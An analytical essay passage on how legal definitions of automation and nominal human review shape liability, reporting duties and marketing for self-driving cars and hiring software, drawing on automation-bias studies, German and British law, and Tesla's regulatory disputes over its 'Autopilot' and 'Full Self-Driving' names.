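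Expertise helps people resist wrong suggestions from automated systems, but not always enough. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
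|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Even the most experienced radiologists were wrong on more than half of the images that came with an incorrect suggestion. They had the training, the image and the authority to disagree, which is roughly what the law assumes when it counts a clinician's review as a safeguard.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to outperform both when people were better at the task than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. So the safety benefit of adding a human supervisor may shrink or disappear as the software improves. The developer's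 legal benefit does not shrink, since most legal definitions of autonomy depend only on whether a human is there.

Supervision sometimes works well, however. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. Software gave each report a risk score, and a technical fault made some of the scores wrong. The staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They did not know about the fault, but they had the details of the call and the family's records, so they could judge the case without the score.

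In a Swedish breast screening trial, software sorted mammograms by risk. One radiologist read every mammogram, and a second also read those the software rated highest. Hernström and colleagues (2025) report that this method found 338 cancers among about 53,000 women, compared with 262 in a group of similar size whose mammograms two radiologists had read in the usual way. It also cut the number of readings by 44%. The trial shows that software and radiologists together can find more cancers with fewer readings than the usual practice when the system's designers choose carefully which images get the most attention from radiologists. Because the trial measured their combined performance, it does not show how often a radiologist corrected the software.

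The results differ partly because the tasks do. The staff in Allegheny County had time and independent information, and errors in the score could conflict with what they already knew. The drivers on the test track had only seconds, and they had come to trust the car after it drove faultlessly for half an hour. If the autonomy line depends only on whether a human supervises, both cases fall on the same side of it.

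### What a developer gains from a nominal human

In its comments on New York's revised draft, BSA described a tool that scores each applicant but lets the recruiter change or ignore the score. It asked whether a company would have to keep evidence that its users did not rely solely on the score, and interpreted the rule as not requiring this because the rule did not mention it. BSA wanted clarity, and companies should not have to guess which records to keep. But without records, a regulator cannot tell a recruiter who considers every applicant from one who has never used the override button. A vendor can then help its customers stay outside the law by adding the button, even if nobody uses it.

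This is attractive because real supervision takes so much staff time. NYU Langone Health, a New York hospital system, told DCWP that it had received 368,536 applications for 12,796 positions in one year (DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2022)). If software recommended rejecting all but one applicant per position, spending five minutes on each of the roughly 356,000 rejections would take almost 30,000 hours, the work of about 15 full-time staff. At ten seconds each, the reviews would take one person about half a year. The hospital cited its application numbers to object to a waiting period before it could use such tools, and did not propose either kind of review.

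The New York State Assembly bill *An Act to amend the labor law* would allow employers to use automated systems for employment decisions only after "meaningful human review". For an employer of this size, the interpretation of "meaningful" could change wage costs by more than a million dollars a year. Applicants would get very different treatment under the two kinds of review, but an employer could describe either as a human decision.

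## Rules that make the line harder to move or less important

An employer gains from a nominal supervisor only if the law treats a decision differently once a person has signed it. Lawmakers can weaken the incentive to appoint one by reducing that difference, or by not letting the party that profits choose whether the decision counts as human or automated. Rules of both kinds already exist, mostly for cars.

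### One payer on both sides

In Germany, the keeper of a car, usually its owner, is liable for the injury and damage it causes on the road even if nobody drove carelessly. According to *Autonomes Fahren* (2026) by the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, the research service of the German parliament, the keeper escapes liability only in cases of force majeure, and a fault in the car's automation does not normally count as force majeure. The driver is also liable unless she proves that she took proper care. The victim can claim directly from the keeper's insurer.

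Suppose, with invented figures, that defective software steers a car into a cyclist in Hamburg and causes €300,000 of harm. If the car has driver assistance, the driver should have been watching, and a court puts 60% of the fault on her. If it has conditional automation and issued no transition demand, she did nothing wrong. The car's insurer cannot normally recover anything from her, because its policy covers her too.

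| | Driver assistance | Conditional automation |
|---|---|---|
| The insurer pays the cyclist | €300,000 | €300,000 |
| The maker repays the insurer, if the insurer proves the defect | €120,000 | €300,000 |
| The maker repays the insurer, if it cannot | €0 | €0 |

The cyclist's claim no longer depends on the category, but the later dispute between the insurer and the maker still does. A maker that expects insurers to prove their cases is €180,000 better off in the lower category.

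The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages report that these recovery claims often fail in practice because software faults are hard to prove and insurers have limited access to the system's data. If the claims always failed, the maker would pay nothing in either column. Liability would then give it no reason to avoid the higher category, but also no reason to make the software safer. A single payer therefore protects victims well, but its effect on safety depends on the insurer's recovery right.

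*Comparative Analysis of Liability Frameworks for Automated Vehicles*, by Roussou, Kontaxi and colleagues, proposes strengthening insurers' right to claim from manufacturers across the EU, with a protocol that sets deadlines and data formats for those claims. Britain's insurer-pays-first rule has the same weak point, as do the many local rules in China that make a vehicle's owner or manager pay first and then claim from the manufacturer.

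The category also matters to victims of very large accidents. Germany caps the keeper's strict liability for death and injury at €5 million per accident, or €10 million if an automated driving function caused the harm. If a car hits a bus queue and causes €8 million of injuries, the victims can collect the full amount without proving fault if an automated driving function caused the crash, but with driver assistance they have to prove somebody's fault to claim the last €3 million. A single cap would remove this difference.

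### A separate definition for each purpose

When one definition decides who pays, who reports crashes and who needs a permit, a party that shifts it can reduce all three burdens at once. Separate definitions would leave less to gain from shifting any one of them. The American crash-reporting order is already partly separate because it does not assign fault, but it still has lighter requirements for Level 2 cars. Applying the same reporting rule to every car that steers and controls its own speed would remove that advantage of the lower rating, and liability could still depend on who had to watch the road.

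Britain, by contrast, uses one decision, authorisation as a self-driving vehicle, to determine whether the insurer pays without proof of fault, whether the person in the driving seat is immune from prosecution for the driving, and whether the maker may advertise the car as self-driving. This is easy for the public to understand, because users may look away in a car sold as self-driving. But it also makes the authorisation decision very valuable, and so worth lobbying over.

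Separate definitions can confuse people even when the separation is unintended, as in German law. Germany's traffic statute uses "highly or fully automated" only for cars at SAE Level 3, while SAE uses "high" for Level 4 and "full" for Level 5. A government bill introduced in early 2026 would replace the German phrase with "automated driving" to match international usage.

Roussou and colleagues suggest a way around the problem, although only for liability. Cars would produce standard, machine-readable signals showing whether the system was on, whether it was within its design conditions, whether a transition demand was active and whether the car was bringing itself to a safe stop. Each law could use the same signals and set its own threshold. Parties could still lobby over each threshold, or ask for every law to adopt the narrowest definition.

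### Classification by a regulator

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the transport secretary decides whether a car is self-driving. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Robotaxis, ADAS and the regulatory framework for self-driving vehicles in Great Britain*, each authorisation must identify the feature that passes the test, how the user switches it on and off, and the places and circumstances in which it passes. A feature that passed only on motorways would not count as self-driving in a city. It is an offence to give false or misleading safety information about a vehicle. The company must also be able to name an individual responsible for the information, who commits an equivalent offence if it is false or misleading, unless they can show due diligence. Much of this has not yet been put into practice, since Simmons & Simmons note that the wider framework depends on further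 regulations.

California doesn't require a carmaker to apply for approval if its system is designed for a watchful driver, but European approval rules cover such systems too. In April 2026, Dutch regulators approved a more restrictive version of Tesla's FSD (Supervised) than the American one and stated that a car with the system "is not self-driving", according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (2026).

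Approval before sale cannot establish how people will use a car, so regulators also need data from after the sale, on ordinary use as well as crashes. Suppose cabin cameras show that drivers of a supervised system look away for half of each trip. The label no longer describes what happens in the car, but moving the car into the higher category would make things worse, because drivers would be permitted to look away from software that still needs them. A better response is to require the manufacturer to improve how the car keeps drivers attentive or to restrict where the system works.

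The cost of regulation can push firms towards the lower category. The Bundesrat (2022), Germany's upper house, published an estimate that the rules for approving and operating cars with high automation would cost businesses about €11.3 million a year, of which commercial keepers would pay €10.5 million and manufacturers €0.8 million. The estimate remains untested, since the German vehicle authority knew of no vehicle with a Level 4 operating permit in April 2026. An operator that finds the duties too expensive can avoid them by putting a driver back in the car, which may or may not make it safer.

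### Shared liability and limits on contracts

Under joint liability, a victim can collect the full amount from any of the parties at fault, and the party that pays then claims the others' shares from them. Courts base each share on how much that party contributed to the harm, so a maker can owe a large share even when its car is in the lower category.

The Tesla verdict shows what happens to victims without joint liability. Florida law generally makes each party pay only its own share of the compensation. Tesla's 33% came to about $43 million, which leaves about $87 million to the driver, George McGee, and few drivers could pay that. Under joint liability, the victims could have collected everything from Tesla, and Tesla would have carried the risk that McGee could not pay it back. The prospect of such bills makes the lower category less attractive to makers. In the earlier example, the maker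 would fit the $100 sensor even below the line once the maker bore more than two-thirds of the harm.

When liability is divided by contribution, the shares are only as reliable as the judgement of whoever sets them. In experiments, people blame a supervising driver heavily even when she could hardly have prevented the crash. A maker can also prepare for a dispute by adding warnings and prompts that the user will probably ignore, and then citing them against her.

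Jointly liable firms can use an indemnity to shift the cost among themselves, and larger firms usually have the bargaining power to demand one. Some of the American model bills would void such contracts for AI developers. The EU's new product liability directive is milder, because a manufacturer that builds a small firm's software into its product loses the right to recover from that firm only if it agreed to waive it. The small firm still has to negotiate for that waiver.

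A ban on indemnities would leave the larger firm other ways to shift the cost. It could pay the supplier less, require the supplier to buy insurance that covers them both, or stop dealing with small suppliers. A total ban would also prohibit useful contracts, such as one that makes a sensor manufacturer pay for failures that only it can prevent. A narrower ban could cover contracts that put the loss on a firm that cannot find or fix the fault, such as a hospital that cannot inspect its vendor's code.

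### Records of who was in control

Cars with automated driving functions in Germany must store their position, the time and duration of the system's use, and any transition demands. After a crash, German law presumes that the driver was at fault. If the log shows that the system was on and had issued no transition demand, she has good evidence that she took proper care. Without a log, she has to rely on her own testimony to rebut the presumption.

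A presumption works better against the party that was supposed to keep the record. In the Hamburg example, where the car has conditional automation and the insurer can prove the defect, the maker repays €300,000 if the system was driving and probably nothing if the woman was. A maker whose log shows that the system was driving would be €300,000 better off without the log, unless a court treats a missing log as proof that the system was on. The EU directive already lets courts presume a defect when a defendant withholds evidence. A presumption about who was driving is more limited, because the insurer would still have to prove the defect.

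A maker can comply and still keep a record that is too thin to be useful, such as a log that covers only the instant of impact. Roussou and colleagues recommend a minimum evidence file that would also include the condition of the sensors and any attempt by the car to reach a safe state. Clyde & Co's *Automated Vehicles on UK Roads* (2025) reports that the Association of British Insurers and Thatcham Research have already written similar, detailed data requirements, and urges the government to put them into the rules on authorisation.

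Records also have drawbacks. They show where and when a person drove, and the Bundestag's researchers warn of tension with data protection law and of uncertainty about what insurers may see, which can delay claims. A fire can also destroy a recorder through nobody's fault, so the presumption should be rebuttable, or the maker should have to keep a copy outside the car.

The same approach could work for decisions about people. An employer that says a recruiter made the decision could be required to show how long she looked at each application and how often she departed from the software's score. If it had no such records, a court or regulator would treat the decision as the software's. Some employers would respond by having recruiters leave each page open for longer, but the rate of disagreement would be harder to fake.

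### Control of names

Rules on naming bar a carmaker that says the driver is responsible from using words that suggest otherwise, so it cannot claim the lower category of automation in court and the higher one in its advertising.

In July 2026 the British government confirmed that it would reserve terms including "self-driving", "driverless" and "autonomous driving" for vehicles formally classed as automated, according to Weightmans' *Government moves to protect "Self-Driving" Terminology*. Using a reserved term for any other vehicle will be an offence. ITS UK, an industry body for transport technology, supported protecting terms but warned that the rules could create further confusion, since the public will also meet automated buses, taxis and goods vehicles with varying abilities (ITS UK, 2025).

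A list of words cannot cover every way of suggesting that a car drives itself, so the 2024 Act also makes it an offence to promote an unauthorised vehicle as self-driving, whatever the wording. That offence is more flexible, but prosecutors will have to argue over what an advertisement implies.

California relies on its law against misleading advertising, which its Department of Motor Vehicles used to bring accusations against Tesla in November 2023. From May 2021, Tesla's marketing had used the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" and described a system designed for trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". After the accusations, Tesla changed the second name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". Following a hearing in July 2025, an administrative law judge found both names misleading and proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences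 for 30 days.

In December the DMV adopted the findings but reduced the penalty (California DMV, *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025). It permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the word "Autopilot" before the dealer suspension would start. Tesla stopped using the word in its California marketing and kept both licences (California DMV, *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*, 2026). Carscoops (2026) reported that Tesla also discontinued the Autopilot feature itself in the United States and Canada.

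Tesla's cars were never "autonomous" under California's permit rules, but that classification did not protect the company here, because advertising law uses a separate definition based on what a buyer would think. The sanction was mild, however, and nearly five years after the advertisements began, Tesla had not lost a day of sales or paid a fine to the DMV.

Tesla has also sued to overturn the finding, arguing that the DMV never proved that consumers were misled, according to Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse 'Full Self-Driving' false advertising ruling*. If a court agrees that the DMV needs such proof, later cases will be slower and more expensive. A fixed list of terms, as in Britain, avoids this problem.

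Buyers have had trouble enforcing advertising law themselves. According to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026), on October 16, 2026, a federal appeals court threw out an order that had let Californian buyers sue Tesla as a group over its self-driving claims. The judges thought too much depended on what each buyer had seen. The court did not decide whether the claims were false, but a buyer who paid a few thousand dollars for software will rarely find it worth suing alone.

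Germany's experience suggests that a regulator gets further when it controls something the company wants. In 2016 the vehicle authority demanded that Tesla stop using "Autopilot" in advertising (Fortune, 2016). A Munich court found the marketing misleading in 2020 (Page, 2020, *German court rules that Tesla's use of Autopilot 'misleading'*), but Tesla reportedly won the case in 2022 (Loveday, *Tesla Reportedly Wins Autopilot & FSD Marketing Lawsuit In Germany*).

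In autumn 2026, Tesla wanted German support for EU-wide approval of Full Self-Driving (FSD). The transport ministry called the name misleading, and Tesla offered to sell the system as "Tesla Assisted Driving". *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback* (Lambert, 2026) found that little else on the German sales page had changed. The page still said the car would drive its owner "almost anywhere" under supervision, and ended with a section headed "The future is autonomous". Tesla's American site kept the old name.

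### What these rules could cost

Making someone else pay can give users less reason to be careful. German law limits this problem by keeping the driver liable for her own fault, and a claim usually raises the keeper's premium. The concern is stronger under joint liability, where a maker may have to pay for a driver who was looking at her phone. Still, a driver with few assets probably cares more about fines and points on her licence than about a judgment she cannot pay.

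Regulators can also come under pressure from the firms they classify, or share their goals. The British government, whose transport secretary will authorise self-driving cars, brought forward pilots of driverless taxis by a year and promoted the technology as worth £42 billion to the economy by 2035. It will therefore be judging products it has promoted, though this doesn't show that it will approve an unsafe car.

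Germany's agreement with Tesla is harder to judge. The ministry promised to back EU approval, which Tesla wanted, and in return got the new name and a limit of 10% above the posted speed. The version approved in the Netherlands reportedly allowed up to 50%. Publishing the test data behind such agreements would let outsiders judge whether the safety concessions were worth the support. Outsiders have even less to examine when a maker classifies its own system, since it need not give reasons for its choice.

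The most serious objection to these rules is that they could delay systems that might save lives. Elon Musk warned that holding up FSD in Europe "will cost lives", according to IBTimes UK's *Tesla Renames FSD in Europe* (2026). He is right if drivers who supervise the system crash less than they would without it. Tesla's German page describes the system as seven times safer than human drivers, but it uses an estimated American average for comparison, which is weak evidence about German roads. Roussou and colleagues raise a related concern about liability in the United States, where an automated car may be safer overall but fail in unfamiliar ways. If juries call those failures defects, they could discourage companies from developing the car. Courts could reduce that risk by weighing a car's overall safety record when deciding whether its design is defective.

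Germany offers some evidence that factors other than liability are holding the technology back. It has had rules for conditional automation since 2017, and victims collect from the keeper's insurer whether the driver or the system was in control. Yet few such cars are on German roads. BMW, like Mercedes, announced in early 2026 that it would drop its Level 3 system, citing high cost and low demand. Studies and companies that the parliamentary researchers reviewed mainly blamed the lack of harmonised international rules, which makes it hard to sell enough cars outside Germany.

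This suggests that liability is not the main obstacle, though it does not rule liability out as a factor. In their chapter on liability, the researchers identify the unsettled division of costs between insurers and manufacturers as the biggest remaining challenge for a wider rollout.
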